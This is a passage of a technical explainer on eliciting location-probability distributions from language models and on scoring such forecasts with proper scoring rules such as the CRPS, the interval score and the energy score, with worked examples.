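Token probabilities measure how predictable a text is, which partly depends on how it is written. Miura (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models as Spatial Priors for Object-Goal Navigation*, listed the objects in real rooms with their coordinates, altered the lists, and compared the probabilities that two models gave to each version. For Qwen3.5-27B, sorting a kitchen's list alphabetically, which moves nothing, typically made the text about 9,000 times as probable, while moving the fixtures away from the walls made it about 650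 times less probable. In 97% of offices, Qwen gave a higher probability to a version with all the furniture piled near the centre than to the real layout. Miura says the likely reason is that a list of similar numbers is easier to predict.

### Probing the model's activations

As a language model processes a prompt, each of its layers produces a list of numbers, called activations. A probe is a small separate model trained to predict something from these activations. In *Eliciting Numerical Predictive Distributions of LLMs Without Autoregression*, Piskorz, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026) used probes to predict the distribution of a language model's numerical answer before the model had written any of it.

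The researchers gave Llama-2-7B about 66,000 artificial series of numbers and drew 100 continuations of each. The probe received the activations from the model's last eight layers at the last token of each series. For each of seven quantiles, from 2.5% to 97.5%, it predicted the order of magnitude first and then the value at that scale. They trained it with a penalty that is lowest, on average, when the prediction is the correct quantile of the model's own answers.

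On new artificial series, the probe's 90% intervals contained 90.5% to 91.3% of Llama's answers, depending on the scale of the numbers. Its 50% intervals contained 48.2% to 52.7%. A related probe for the mean predicted the next value about as accurately as the average of 20 to 25 sampled answers, using much less computation.

The results were weaker on unfamiliar data. The researchers collected about 45,000 series from 31 real-world datasets, such as numbers of births and air passengers. When a probe was trained on some series from every dataset, its 90% intervals contained 88.5% of Llama's answers. Coverage fell to 82.1% on datasets left out of training, and to 67.7% for a probe trained only on artificial series. Each new language model also needs its own probe.

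All these percentages are shares of Llama's answers, not of the true values. If Llama is overconfident, even a perfect probe will reproduce that. The method would also need changes to work for positions, because separate quantiles for latitude and longitude would again lose track of which latitude goes with which longitude. A probe that predicted the weights and centres of several candidates would avoid this, but someone would have to train and test it.

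Other researchers have used probes to estimate coordinates, but as single points rather than distributions. *From Geographic Memory to Spatial Generalization in Large Language Models* (2026) describes probes that estimate the latitude and longitude of a described place, with errors that mostly shrink towards the last layers. However, a successful probe doesn't show that the language model itself uses the information. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) reports that a similar probe works on GloVe, a much simpler system that represents each word by a fixed list of numbers based on which words occur together. From place names alone, the probe explained 47% of the variation in latitude and 53% in longitude.

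### Asking about every point on a grid

We can name a place and ask a model whether something is there, instead of asking where it is. One series of "blind model" maps does this by asking a language model whether each point on a grid of latitudes and longitudes is over land or water. The shade at each point shows the probabilities of the tokens for "Land" and "Water", rescaled to sum to one. If a provider hides the probabilities, asking the same question a few times gives a rough substitute. Some smaller models produce smooth blobs roughly where the continents should be, and many larger ones produce recognisable coastlines. With points two degrees apart, a map takes about 16,000 questions.

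Abbasi and colleagues did something similar for Austria, asking about 840 points spaced 10 km apart. Gemini 2.0 Flash named the right federal state for 86% of them and GPT-4o for 81%. Neither model's answers accurately reproduced the states' shapes when mapped.

To locate a photo, we would ask whether it came from each cell of the grid. This can reveal any number of peaks in any shape. But a photo comes from only one cell, so the probabilities have to sum to one, and separate answers give no guarantee of that. Suppose a model gives the correct cell 90% and hedges with 1% for each of the other 16,199. The total is then about 163, and after rescaling, the correct cell is left with just 0.55%. Tiny errors in the "no" answers can drown out a confident and correct "yes". (The land-or-water maps don't have this problem, since any number of points can be on land.)

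Coordinates are also an awkward way to specify a place to a language model. *Seeing Is Locating* (2026) describes models that have rich knowledge of named places but struggle when a prompt gives the location as coordinates. A blurred map may therefore be partly due to the use of coordinates in the question. Asking first about countries and then about regions within them would use names instead and take far fewer questions.

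### Which distribution is the model's belief?

The digit tree, sampling at a temperature of 1, and a probe trained on samples all estimate how often the model would write each answer. With the same prompt and no reasoning, they should agree, apart from sampling error and the probe's mistakes. By contrast, a radius, set of quantiles or list of candidates that the model states in its reply is a claim about the world. The way language models work does not guarantee that this claim will match the frequencies of the answers.

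Huang and colleagues found a large mismatch between two ways of getting a distribution from the same model. Its stated distribution covered 35 airports, while repeated requests for a single choice produced only two. The Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero for identical distributions, was 0.64 at a temperature of 0.2 and 0.61 at a temperature of 1, so temperature explains little of the gap. The divergence between Llama models of different sizes, asked in the same way, was only 0.36 to 0.50.

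Changing how a model makes its predictions can also change how confident they are. Biggs and Willis used Qwen-3.6-27B to fill in missing values in a series, either reading the token probabilities for each value separately or letting the model write the values one after another. On measurements of carbon dioxide in the air, the separate predictions were broad and had a CRPS of 0.62. The values written in sequence were far too confident and scored much worse, at 1.52. On a simple series with a sudden jump that the prompt had described, the values written in sequence did better, scoring 0.01 against 0.12.

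Small changes in wording also matter. When Miura asked Qwen to generate living rooms by imagining a walk through them, the share of objects near a wall was 26 percentage points lower than expected from their sizes alone. When the imagined walk followed the walls, the share was 19 points higher than expected. In real living rooms, it was 16 points lower than expected.

The most accurate method depends on the task. *BehaviorBench* (2026) compares models' predictions of how groups of people behave and finds that stated distributions tend to be closer to the truth than those built from repeated answers. But a model may have read about how varied a group's behaviour is, so the result may not apply to its uncertainty about a single photo.

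There is some evidence that capable models have something like a single belief behind their various answers. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, asked models 16 questions about each of 500 cases in three fields, such as whether a patient has chronic kidney disease. Some questions asked for a probability, while others asked for a decision or offered a bet. The researchers then tested whether one hidden number per case could predict the answers. For the most capable models it predicted them well, and a single stated probability provided over 90% of its predictive value. Weaker models' answers were much less consistent with one another. The hidden number could also change as a model reasoned.

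The same kind of test would work for positions, even though the questions so far were all yes-or-no and a belief about a position can't be reduced to one number. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) proposes asking a model for its probabilities and, in a separate conversation, for a decision. Suppose a model states a 60% probability of Québec for many photos, but when asked where to send a search party, it chooses Québec for some and Scandinavia for others. If the photos for which it chose Québec come from there more often than the others do, its decisions use information that its stated probabilities left out.

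None of the seven methods can therefore claim to give "the" belief by definition. For scoring, it makes more sense to treat each combination of model, prompt and method as a separate forecaster and to find out which does best. The choice also depends on how much access the provider allows:

| Method | Access needed | Can it express several peaks? |
|---|---|---|
| Centre and radius | Text only | No |
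| Quantiles of latitude and longitude | Text only | Only roughly for each coordinate, without the pairing |
| Weighted list of candidates | Text only | Yes |
| Repeated sampling | Text only, with many repeats and preferably control of the temperature | Yes |
| Digit tree | Log-probabilities for every digit | Yes |
| Probe for quantiles | Weights, to obtain the activations | Only roughly for each coordinate, without the pairing |
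| Grid of questions | Log-probabilities, or text only with repeats | Yes |

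## How is a distribution over a single number scored?

A latitude, a longitude or a distance from a landmark is a single number. *Decompositions of the mean continuous ranked probability score* (Arnold, Walz and colleagues, 2024) calls the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) the most commonly used score for probabilistic forecasts of such numbers. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) uses it to guide the development of its forecasts, according to *A new tool to understand changes in ensemble forecast skill* (Leutbecher and Haiden).

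### The area between two curves

In the three-town example, consider only how far east the photo was taken. Town A is at 0 km, C at 150 km and B at 300 km, and the model gives them probabilities of 0.40, 0.25 and 0.35. The model's cumulative curve, *F*(*x*), is the probability that the photo comes from *x* or further west. It jumps to 0.40 at A, to 0.65 at C and to 1 at B. Someone who knew the true position *y* would draw a single step from 0 to 1 at *y*. To get the CRPS, we square the gap between the two curves and add it up along the whole line:

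CRPS(*F*, *y*) = ∫ (*F*(*x*) − 1{*y* ≤ *x*})² d*x*,

where 1{*y* ≤ *x*} is 1 if *y* ≤ *x* and 0 otherwise.

If the photo is from A, the gap is 0.60 between A and C and 0.35 between C and B. The CRPS is then 150 × 0.60² + 150 × 0.35², or about 72 km. It would be 42 km for a photo from C and 87 km for one from B.

At each *x*, the squared gap is the Brier score for the question "Does the photo come from *x* or further west?" The CRPS adds up the Brier scores for all these questions, which makes it easy to prove that honesty is the best policy. Suppose a forecaster believes the curve *G* but reports *F*. By the algebra given earlier for the Brier score, the expected penalty at *x* is (*F*(*x*) − *G*(*x*))² + *G*(*x*)(1 − *G*(*x*)). Adding this up over the line gives

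expected CRPS = ∫ (*F*(*x*) − *G*(*x*))² d*x* + ∫ *G*(*x*)(1 − *G*(*x*)) d*x*.

The forecaster's report has no effect on the second integral. The first is zero only if *F* and *G* are the same curve, so the CRPS is strictly proper. (This requires distributions with a finite mean, which any distribution over latitudes has.)

### Average distance minus half the spread

The CRPS also has a second formula, which is often easier to use:

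CRPS(*F*, *y*) = E|*X* − *y*| − ½E|*X* − *X*′|.

Here *X* and *X*′ are two independent draws from the forecast, and E means the average over draws. The first term is the average distance from a draw to the truth, and the second is half the average distance between two draws.

To see that the two formulas agree, let *H* be the step function 1{*y* ≤ *x*}. The distance between two numbers is the length of the interval of points *x* that are at or above one but below the other. Averaging over draws gives E|*X* − *y*| = ∫ (*F* + *H* − 2*FH*) d*x* and ½E|*X* − *X*′| = ∫ *F*(1 − *F*) d*x*. Subtracting the second from the first gives ∫ (*F*² − 2*FH* + *H*) d*x*. Since *H* is 0 or 1, *H* = *H*², so this integral equals ∫ (*F* − *H*)² d*x*.

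On its own, the first term would reward false certainty, because a forecaster could minimise it by putting all the probability on the median. The second term rewards spread, and the size of that reward has to be exactly right. Gneiting and Raftery discuss a published criterion that instead penalises spread, by adding the forecast's variance to the squared error of its mean. Under that criterion, the best report is always a single point, however uncertain the forecaster is.

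Two draws from a point forecast are always equal, so the second term is zero and the CRPS is the absolute error. We can therefore use the CRPS, in kilometres, to compare a model that gives one number with a model that gives a distribution. In the three-town example, the best single answer is C's position, with an expected error of 112.5 km. Reporting all three probabilities gives an expected CRPS of 70.1 km.

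For a bell curve with centre *μ* and standard deviation *σ*, Gneiting and Raftery give an exact formula. With *z* = (*y* − *μ*)/*σ*, and with *φ* and Φ for the density and cumulative curve of the standard bell curve, it is

CRPS = *σ* [*z*(2Φ(*z*) − 1) + 2*φ*(*z*) − 1/√π].

If *σ* is 100 km, the score is 23 km when the true value is at the centre, 60 km when it is 100 km away and 244 km when it is 300 km away.

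### Scoring quantiles and intervals

If a model states only a few quantiles, we can score each one with the pinball score. If the model gives *r* as its quantile at level *α* and the true value is *y*, the penalty is *α*(*y* − *r*) when *y* is above *r* and (1 − *α*)(*r* − *y*) when it is below. For a 90% quantile, each kilometre of error adds 0.9 to the penalty if the answer was too low and 0.1 if it was too high.

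This rule makes honesty optimal. Raising *r* by a kilometre lowers the penalty by *α* whenever the truth is above *r* and raises it by 1 − *α* whenever the truth is below. The expected decrease and increase balance when the probability that the truth is below *r* is exactly *α*, which means *r* is the *α*-quantile.

The CRPS is twice the pinball score averaged over all levels from 0 to 1. An average over a few levels, such as 5%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 95%, is a rough substitute that doesn't require guessing the shape of the model's predicted distribution beyond its outermost quantiles.

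An interval can be scored with the interval score, also known as the Winkler score, which Gneiting and Raftery trace to Dunsmore in 1968 and Winkler in 1972. A forecaster gives an interval that should contain the truth with probability 1 − *α*, with equal chances of the truth falling above or below it. The score is the interval's width plus 2/*α* times the distance by which the truth lies outside it. For a 90% interval, each kilometre outside adds as much to the score as 20 kilometres of extra width. The score also equals the sum of the two endpoints' pinball scores multiplied by 2/*α*.

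It may seem enough to check that intervals have the right coverage and then prefer the narrowest. Gneiting and Raftery tested this on 100,000 forecasts of a simulated series whose next value was sometimes easy and sometimes hard to predict. They compared three kinds of 95% interval:

| Interval | Coverage | Average width | Interval score |
|---|---|---|---|
| True quantiles, given the latest value | 95.01% | 4.00 | 9.55 |
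| The same long-run interval every time | 95.08% | 5.45 | 16.09 |
| Narrowest on average for 95% coverage | 94.98% | 3.79 | 10.64 |

The narrowest intervals had a low average width because they shrank to a single point when the next value was hardest to predict. They missed in those cases but made up for the misses by covering the easy cases more often. A geolocation model could do the same by drawing large regions around obvious landmarks and tiny ones for featureless beaches. The intervals based on the true quantiles had the best interval score.

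### Too narrow or too wide?

The main alternative to the CRPS is the log score, which is minus the logarithm of the forecast's density at the true answer. Both scores are strictly proper, but they differ in how severely they penalise various kinds of dishonesty or error.

Suppose a model's errors in latitude, measured in kilometres, follow a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 100 km. The model reports a bell curve around its best guess but may state the wrong standard deviation, *s*. If the true one is *σ*, then

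expected CRPS = √(2/π) · √(*s*² + *σ*²) − *s*/√π,

expected log score = log *s* + *σ*²/(2*s*²) + a constant.

The table leaves out the constant, which is the same in every row. Log scores are in nats, the unit for natural logarithms.

| Stated standard deviation | Expected CRPS | Expected log score | Expected interval score (90%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 km | 70.1 km | 15.5 nats | 1,089 km |
| 100 km (honest) | 56.4 km | 5.1 nats | 413 km |
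| 500 km | 124.7 km | 6.2 nats | 1,645 km |

One of the dishonest forecasts is five times too narrow and the other is five times too wide. The wide one is much worse under the CRPS, but the narrow one is far worse under the log score. The narrow forecast scores more than 10 nats worse than the honest one, so the honest forecast typically gives the truth a density about 33,000 times higher. The wide forecast scores only about 1.1 nats worse than the honest one, a factor of three in density.

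The CRPS limits the penalty for overconfidence. As the stated standard deviation shrinks towards zero, the expected CRPS rises only to the average absolute error, 79.8 km, while the expected log score rises without bound. Stating the correct standard deviation instead of zero therefore improves the expected CRPS by just 29% in this example. The penalty for excessive caution has no limit, and a stated standard deviation above 283 km gives a worse expected CRPS than a stated standard deviation of zero. A model can get a good CRPS by making accurate guesses while badly understating its uncertainty, which matters if we want to detect overconfident models.

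Which forecast is best can also depend on the score when no available forecast is quite right. Gneiting and Raftery took 16,015 forecasts of air pressure in the Pacific Northwest, made 48 hours ahead from five runs of a weather model. They turned each set of five into a bell curve. Because the runs were too close together, they multiplied the curve's standard deviation by a fixed factor. The best factor was 1.62 under the CRPS and 2.41 under the log score. The 50% intervals had the right coverage at a factor of 1.78, and the 90% intervals at 2.11.

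The log score favoured the larger factor because the five runs sometimes gave nearly the same number. The bell curve was then extremely narrow, and a true value slightly outside it received an enormous penalty. Gneiting and Raftery consider the CRPS an attractive alternative because it is less sensitive to such extreme cases. But the log score's sensitivity is useful if those cases are confident errors that a user would want to know about.

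They also tried two improper scores that look reasonable: the density at the truth without the logarithm, and the probability within one millibar of the truth. The best factors were 0.05 and 0.02, respectively, so forecasts with almost no uncertainty scored best under both. In geolocation, grading a model by the probability it put within 25 km of the true place would create a similar incentive.

Because the CRPS is in kilometres, the hardest photos can dominate its average. A well-calibrated bell curve with a standard deviation of 1,000 km contributes about 564 km on average, and one with a standard deviation of 1 km contributes about half a kilometre, so even large relative errors in the uncertainty of the easy photos barely affect the total. *Scoring rules and performance, new analysis of expert judgment data* (Nane and Cooke, 2024) introduces a version of the CRPS that does not depend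 on the scale of the quantity. With the log score, getting the standard deviation wrong by a given factor worsens the average score by the same number of nats at any scale.

### Should near misses count?

Suppose two models assign the same density to a photo's true latitude. One puts the rest of its probability within 100 km of the truth, and the other puts it more than 1,000 km further north. Both get the same log score, which depends only on the density at the truth, but the first gets a better CRPS.

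Statisticians have disagreed about whether a score should consider how far the forecast's probability lies from the true value. According to Gneiting and Raftery, Bernardo argued in 1979 that only the probability a scientist gives to a small interval around the true value should count. He proved that, under some technical conditions, the log score is essentially the only proper score that depends only on the density at the true value. Atmospheric scientists had already proposed scores that take distance into account, which Gneiting and Raftery consider especially desirable for distributions with several peaks.

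Bernardo's position connects naturally to hypothesis testing, because when two fully specified models forecast the same data, the difference between their total log scores is the logarithm of the Bayes factor, a standard measure of how strongly the data favour one model over the other. The credit that the CRPS gives for near misses can also look odd in a single case. Suppose a photo is equally likely to come from 0 km or 300 km east. An honest forecast has a CRPS of 75 km either way. If the truth is 0 km, a model that claims to be certain of 50 km gets a better score, 50 km, even though it gave the true location no probability. If the truth is 300 km, it gets 250 km, so its average is 150 km, twice that of the honest forecast. The CRPS is therefore much more informative as an average over many cases than as a score for one photo.

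The argument for scoring by distance is that people use locations to go somewhere, search an area or send help, and being 5 km off is usually much less serious than being 5,000 km off. The log score is also harder to use with a list of exact points, which has no density and must first be turned into a smooth curve. This step can introduce errors. *Evaluating ensemble forecasts by the Ignorance score* (2014) shows that the log score of a bell curve fitted to a small ensemble is biased, and gives a correction.

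Rounded data cause another problem for the log score. Gneiting and Raftery describe a 2005 forecasting competition in which the true values were limited to certain numbers, so contestants could improve their log scores by placing very tall, thin spikes of density on those numbers. The same trick would work on a benchmark that stores coordinates to two decimal places if it used the log score, but not if it used the CRPS.

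*The theory of proper scoring rules*, from the Python library scoringrules, describes a score that uses the log score instead of the Brier score for each question "*x* or further west?" This score is sensitive to distance, but it penalizes false certainty without limit, so any point forecast that misses gets an infinite score. For most uses of locations, the ordinary CRPS is the more sensible main score, and the log score is a good additional check for overconfidence when the model provides a density.

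### Small ensembles make honest models look worse

When a model's distribution is available only as *m* sampled answers, *x*₁ to *x*ₘ, the obvious way to estimate the CRPS is to treat them as the whole distribution:

plain CRPS = (1/*m*) Σ |*x*ᵢ − *y*| − (1/2*m*²) ΣΣ |*x*ᵢ − *x*ⱼ|.

The double sum runs over all *m*² pairs, including the *m* pairs that compare a sample with itself. Those distances are zero, so the formula underestimates the spread and subtracts too little for it. On average, this makes the plain score too high by E|*X* − *X*′|/(2*m*). If the samples come from the true distribution, the correct expected score is ½E|*X* − *X*′|, and the plain score averages 1 + 1/*m* times that value.

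In the example with a true standard deviation of 100 km, two samples from the true distribution have an expected score of 84.6 km instead of 56.4 km. A model that gave only its best guess would look better, with an expected score of 79.8 km. The inflation also makes it unfair to compare a model sampled five times with one sampled a hundred times.

Ferro shows in *Fair scores for ensemble forecasts* that the plain formula also changes which distribution it is best to sample from. He calculated the best-scoring standard deviation for ensembles of two, four and eight members. The last row of the table applies the same calculation to 25, the number of trajectories that Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) drew in *LLM as Forecasting Planner* when testing forecasts guided by language models.

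| Number of samples | Expected plain CRPS if honest | Standard deviation that scores best |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 84.6 km | 38 km |
| 4 | 70.5 km | 63 km |
| 8 | 63.5 km | 79 km |
| 25 | 58.7 km | 92 km |

The solution is to leave out the pairs in which a sample is compared with itself, and divide by the number of pairs that remain:

fair CRPS = (1/*m*) Σ |*x*ᵢ − *y*| − (1/2*m*(*m* − 1)) ΣΣ |*x*ᵢ − *x*ⱼ|.

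This fair version needs at least two samples. If they are independent, its expected value is the CRPS of the underlying distribution, however many there are. The correction might not change a ranking. On two sets of seasonal rainfall forecasts, Ferro found that the fair scores were about 5% lower than the plain ones, but that the ranking stayed the same.

The plain score is still appropriate if we want to know how useful five answers are to someone. *Ensemble forecasts*, by scoringrules, explains that the library uses it by default because people who act on an ensemble have only the sampled values, not the underlying distribution. To measure how good the model's distribution is, we should use the fair score.

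### How chosen points exploit the fair score

The fair score is fair only if the points are independent random draws. Ferro explains why no score can force a forecaster to submit such draws. For any belief about the truth, each possible set of points has an expected score. A forecaster can work out which set has the best expected score and submit it every time, instead of drawing points at random.

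This does little harm with the plain CRPS. Ferro cites a result by Bröcker that the best *m* points are the quantiles of the forecaster's belief at the evenly spaced levels (*i* − ½)/*m*, for *i* from 1 to *m*. A forecaster allowed two points would choose the 25% and 75% quantiles, which summarize a distribution reasonably well.

With the fair CRPS, the levels are (*i* − 1)/(*m* − 1), as a formula in the scoringrules documentation implies. The best two points are then the 0% and 100% quantiles, the lowest and highest possible values. Wherever the truth lies between them, its average distance from the two points is half the distance between them, so the score is zero. A model that answered "90° south" and "90° north" for every photo would get a perfect fair CRPS for latitude. With three points, a model could add its median to these two extremes and score one-third of the median's error. In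 the 100 km example, that is 26.6 km on average, less than half the 56.4 km of an honest sample.

We should therefore choose the formula based on how we obtain the answers. Answers from separate conversations with a language model, with the same prompt and temperature, are independent draws, so the fair version suits them. Candidates listed in one reply are not independent, because earlier items can influence later ones. We should score such a list as a distribution, using the probabilities the model gives, or equal weights if it gives none.

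A model can learn to exploit these loopholes during training even if nobody intends it to. Lang, Leutbecher and Hatfield (2026), in *On the sensitivity of machine-learned probabilistic weather forecast models*, point out that if all but one of an ensemble's members equal the truth, the fair CRPS is zero wherever the last member is, so training on it does nothing to correct that member. For the CRPS version of their weather model, they used a mixture of 95% fair and 5% plain CRPS, which removes the problem but adds a slight bias.

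The fair CRPS can also fail, less obviously, when software adjusts the members of an ensemble together. *Ensemble-size-dependence of deep-learning post-processing methods* (Roberts, 2026) analyses a simple correction that moves each member towards or away from the ensemble's average. Every adjusted member depends on that average, so the members are no longer independent. Roberts shows that minimising the fair CRPS then makes the ensemble too wide, even if it was already perfectly reliable. When the cases differ from one another by much more than the forecast errors, his formulas imply that the best-scoring adjustment pushes the members of a three-member ensemble about 2.4 times as far from their average. For nine members the factor is about 1.3, and for two there is no finite optimum. Roberts avoids the problem with a neural network that corrects each member using the whole course of that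 member's forecast but no information from the others.

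## How is a distribution over a position scored?

The simplest way to extend the CRPS to positions is to score latitude and longitude separately and add the two scores. This fails to distinguish between very different maps that have the same distribution of latitudes and the same distribution of longitudes.

### Same coordinates, different places

Suppose a photo was taken at the south-west corner of a square region with sides of 300 km. One model gives 50% to the south-west corner and 50% to the north-east. Another gives 50% to the north-west and 50% to the south-east. Both models therefore give 50% each to the western and eastern edges, and 50% each to the northern and southern edges. Each model gets a CRPS of 75 km for the east-west position and 75 km for the north-south position, even though the second model gave the correct corner no probability.

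The sum of the two scores is still proper, but not strictly proper, because some dishonest reports tie with the honest one. *Training Calibrated Conditional Generative Models with a Sample-Only Coverage Loss* (Remy, Rossellini and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about images, where researchers often sum the CRPS over all pixels. The total identifies the right distribution for each pixel but not how the pixels depend on each other.

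### The energy score

Gneiting and Raftery's energy score takes the second formula for the CRPS and replaces the difference between two numbers with the straight-line distance between two points:

ES(*P*, *y*) = E‖*X* − *y*‖ − ½E‖*X* − *X*′‖.

Here *P* is the forecast, *X* and *X*′ are two independent draws from it, *y* is the true position, and ‖ ‖ is the straight-line distance between two points. As in the CRPS, the first term is the average distance from a draw to the truth, and the second gives just enough credit for spread that forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they actually believe.

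In the square, the first model's energy score is 106 km and the second's is 194 km. Like the CRPS, the score is in kilometres and equals the distance error when the forecast is a single point. (Some papers, including that of Remy and colleagues, use twice this formula, so it is worth checking before comparing published figures.)

The proof that honesty is optimal uses the energy distance, which measures how different two distributions are. Székely and Rizzo (2013), in *Energy statistics*, review the family of methods based on it. If *X* and *X*′ come from *P*, and *Y* and *Y*′ come from another distribution *Q*, its square is

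*D*²(*P*, *Q*) = 2E‖*X* − *Y*‖ − E‖*X* − *X*′‖ − E‖*Y* − *Y*′‖.

This is zero if *P* and *Q* are the same and positive otherwise. *MoveBench* (2026), a benchmark for forecasting the movements of wild animals, uses it to explain the energy score. An animal ends up in only one place, so we never see the distribution *Q* that its position came from. But if the true position is a draw from *Q*, then

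expected ES = ½*D*²(*P*, *Q*) + ½E‖*Y* − *Y*′‖.

The forecaster cannot change the last term, so the best report is the one that makes the energy distance zero, which is *Q* itself.

Projecting the map onto lines shows why *D*² can't be negative. When two points are projected perpendicularly onto a line, the distance between them, averaged over all directions of the line, is 2/π (about 64%) of their distance on the map. The energy score is therefore π/2 times the average CRPS of the projected forecast over all directions. An honest forecast has the best expected CRPS in every direction. Any other forecast does worse in some directions, because two different distributions can't have the same projection in every direction.

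Adding the scores for latitude and longitude uses only two of these directions. Along the square's diagonal from south-west to north-east, one model puts its probability at the two ends and the other puts all of it in the middle, so scoring in that direction distinguishes them.

A more general version raises every distance to a power *β*. *Multivariate Forecasting Evaluation* (Ziel and Berk, 2019) states that the score is strictly proper for any *β* between 0 and 2, and 1 is the usual choice. When *β* is exactly 2, the score reduces to the squared distance between the forecast's mean and the truth, so the forecast's spread no longer affects it.

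For an ensemble, we replace the expectations with averages over the sampled points. The bias in small ensembles and its correction are the same as for the CRPS.

### The three towns again

Towns A, B and C are 300 km from one another, and the model's probabilities for them are 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25. Suppose it reports these probabilities unchanged and the photo is from A. The average distance from a draw to A is 0.60 × 300 = 180 km. Two draws are different towns 65.5% of the time, so half the average distance between them is 98.25 km. The score is 180 − 98.25 = 81.75 km.

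The table gives the scores for this and other reports, in kilometres. The last column is the average if the model's belief is right.

| Report | Truth is A | Truth is B | Truth is C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40, 0.35, 0.25 (honest) | 81.75 | 96.75 | 126.75 | 98.25 |
| 0.90, 0.05, 0.05 | 2.25 | 257.25 | 257.25 | 155.25 |
| The point (122, 50) | 132 | 185 | 212 | 170 |
| Town A | 0 | 300 | 300 | 180 |

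The point (122, 50) has the lowest mean error of any single guess, but the honest distribution still scores about 72 km better. Even the badly overconfident distribution scores better than any single point.

Because these towns are equally far apart, the energy score is 150 km times the original Brier score. When the distances differ, the two scores are no longer proportional. Wrongly moving a probability *ε* from one place to another raises the expected energy score by *ε*² times the distance between them. If C were 3,000 km from both other towns, wrongly moving 0.10 from A to B would raise the expected energy score by 3 km, and wrongly moving it from A to C would raise it by 30 km. Both mistakes would raise the expected Brier score by the same amount.

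### Scoring a centre and a radius

Some models give only a centre and a radius *r* for a disc that should contain the true place with probability 1 − *α*. We could turn the disc into a bell curve and use the energy score, but this means assuming a shape that the model never stated. Alternatively, we can score the disc itself. If the true place is at a distance *d* from the centre, the score is

disc score = *r* + (1/*α*) · max(0, *d* − *r*).

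For a 90% disc, *α* is 0.1, so each kilometre that the true position lies outside the disc adds as much to the score as 10 km of extra radius. For a single number, the formula gives half the interval score.

The disc score is the distance *d* plus 1/*α* times the pinball score for the (1 − *α*)-quantile of *d*. The choice of radius doesn't affect *d*, so for a given centre, a model gets its best expected score by reporting as its radius the (1 − *α*)-quantile of *d* under its own distribution.

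Suppose a model's uncertainty is a round bell curve with a true 90% radius of 100 km. Reporting a radius of 100 km gives an average disc score of 119 km. Reporting 50 km gives 215 km, and reporting 200 km gives 200 km.

The score also affects which centre a model should choose. For a 90% disc with an honest radius, the expected score is the average distance from the centre to the truth in the worst 10% of cases. The best centre is the one that minimises this average. For a single round peak, that is the middle of the peak. For the three towns, it is the centre of the triangle, where a disc with a radius of 173 km scores 173 km. A disc centred on A would need a radius of 300 km and score 300 km.

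This preference can produce strange answers. Suppose a model gives 94% probability to one spot in Québec and 6% to one in southern Scandinavia. A tiny disc around the Québec spot would hold more than the required 90%. Yet the best-scoring disc is centred halfway between the two spots, in the Atlantic, and is large enough to reach both. With two candidates, the best disc is centred on the likelier one only if the other's probability is below *α*/2, which is 5% here.

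The disc score is therefore suitable when the candidates are close together. Otherwise, we could fix the centre beforehand and score only the radius, or ask for a weighted list of candidates and use the energy score.

### Is the energy score too forgiving about shape?

A strictly proper score can still favour the honest forecast by only a small margin. Stock's dissertation on scoring rules for several variables at once uses "discrimination ability" for how clearly a score separates significantly wrong forecasts from right ones. The main criticism of the energy score is that it discriminates poorly when a forecast has the right spread in each coordinate but the wrong relationship between the coordinates.

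Pinson and Tastu made this criticism in 2013, using simulated pairs of numbers that followed bell curves. *Evaluating the Discrimination Ability of Proper Multivariate Scoring Rules* (Alexander, Coulon and colleagues, 2021) cites Pinson and Tastu's worst case, in which the energy score changes by only 7% when a forecast treats two perfectly correlated numbers as uncorrelated.

The energy score can penalize a model only slightly for ignoring the correlation between latitude and longitude, even when that is a serious mistake. For example, suppose a photo was taken somewhere along a straight road running north-east, and the uncertainty is a bell curve with a standard deviation of 100 km along the road and 1 km across it. A model instead reports a round bell curve, with the correct standard deviation of about 71 km in both latitude and longitude. Its expected energy score is 60.6 km, about 7%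 worse than the 56.4 km for the correct distribution. But its 90% region covers 50 times the area, so a search party relying on it would have far more ground to cover.

The earlier example of the three towns gives a similar result. The model's distribution for each coordinate was correct, but combining them as if they were independent put 38% of the probability in three spots with no town. The expected energy score of that forecast is 103.1 km, only 5% worse than the 98.25 km for the honest forecast.

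*Learning joint predictive distributions from observations with coordinate-aware covariance bounds* (Yi and Seo, 2026) gives an example with real data. Its model forecasts five weather variables at Korean stations, including two air pressures that rise and fall almost together. An earlier version greatly overestimated the uncertainty in the difference between the two pressures. Changing how the model represented its outputs cut the CRPS for that difference by 40–67%, depending on how far ahead the forecast was, and improved the joint log score for all five variables by 1.65 to 2.15 nats. But the average energy score improved by only 0.26%.

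#### The log score and the variogram score

One response is to use the log score as well. In the road example, the round forecast's expected log score is 3.9 nats worse than the honest one's, which is the natural log of the factor of 50 in area. But the log score requires a density, which an ensemble doesn't have.

Scheuerer and Hamill (2015) proposed an alternative that works with ensembles, in *Variogram-Based Proper Scoring Rules for Probabilistic Forecasts of Multivariate Quantities*. Their variogram score considers the differences between pairs of components:

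VS = ΣΣ *w*ᵢⱼ (|*y*ᵢ − *y*ⱼ|^*p* − E|*X*ᵢ − *X*ⱼ|^*p*)².

The sum runs over all pairs of components *i* and *j*, the weights *w*ᵢⱼ are often all 1, and *p* is often 0.5. For example, if two sites usually have similar wind speeds, a forecast that treats them as unrelated will predict differences that are too large. In simulations and in a test on wind speeds at five wind parks in Colorado, this score detected wrong correlations distinctly better than existing scores did.

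The variogram score is much less useful for a single position. With only two components, it compares how far east a place is with how far north it is, and that difference depends on where we put the origin of the map. In the square, if the photo is from the south-west corner, the model that named the south-west and north-east corners gets a perfect score of zero, and so does a model that is certain of a point 1,000 km east and 1,000 km north of the south-west corner. The variogram score is proper but not strictly proper, so it can only supplement another score. It makes more sense for the positions of several objects, or of one object at several times.

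#### How much does a 5% difference matter?

Ziel and Berk dispute the criticism itself. They repeated Pinson and Tastu's simulation and found the same small percentages. When the true correlation was −0.8 and the forecast said 0.3, the energy score worsened by about 5%, the variogram score by about 25%, and the Dawid–Sebastiani score by about 175%. (The last of these depends only on a forecast's means, variances and correlations, and it is equivalent to the log score for bell curves.)

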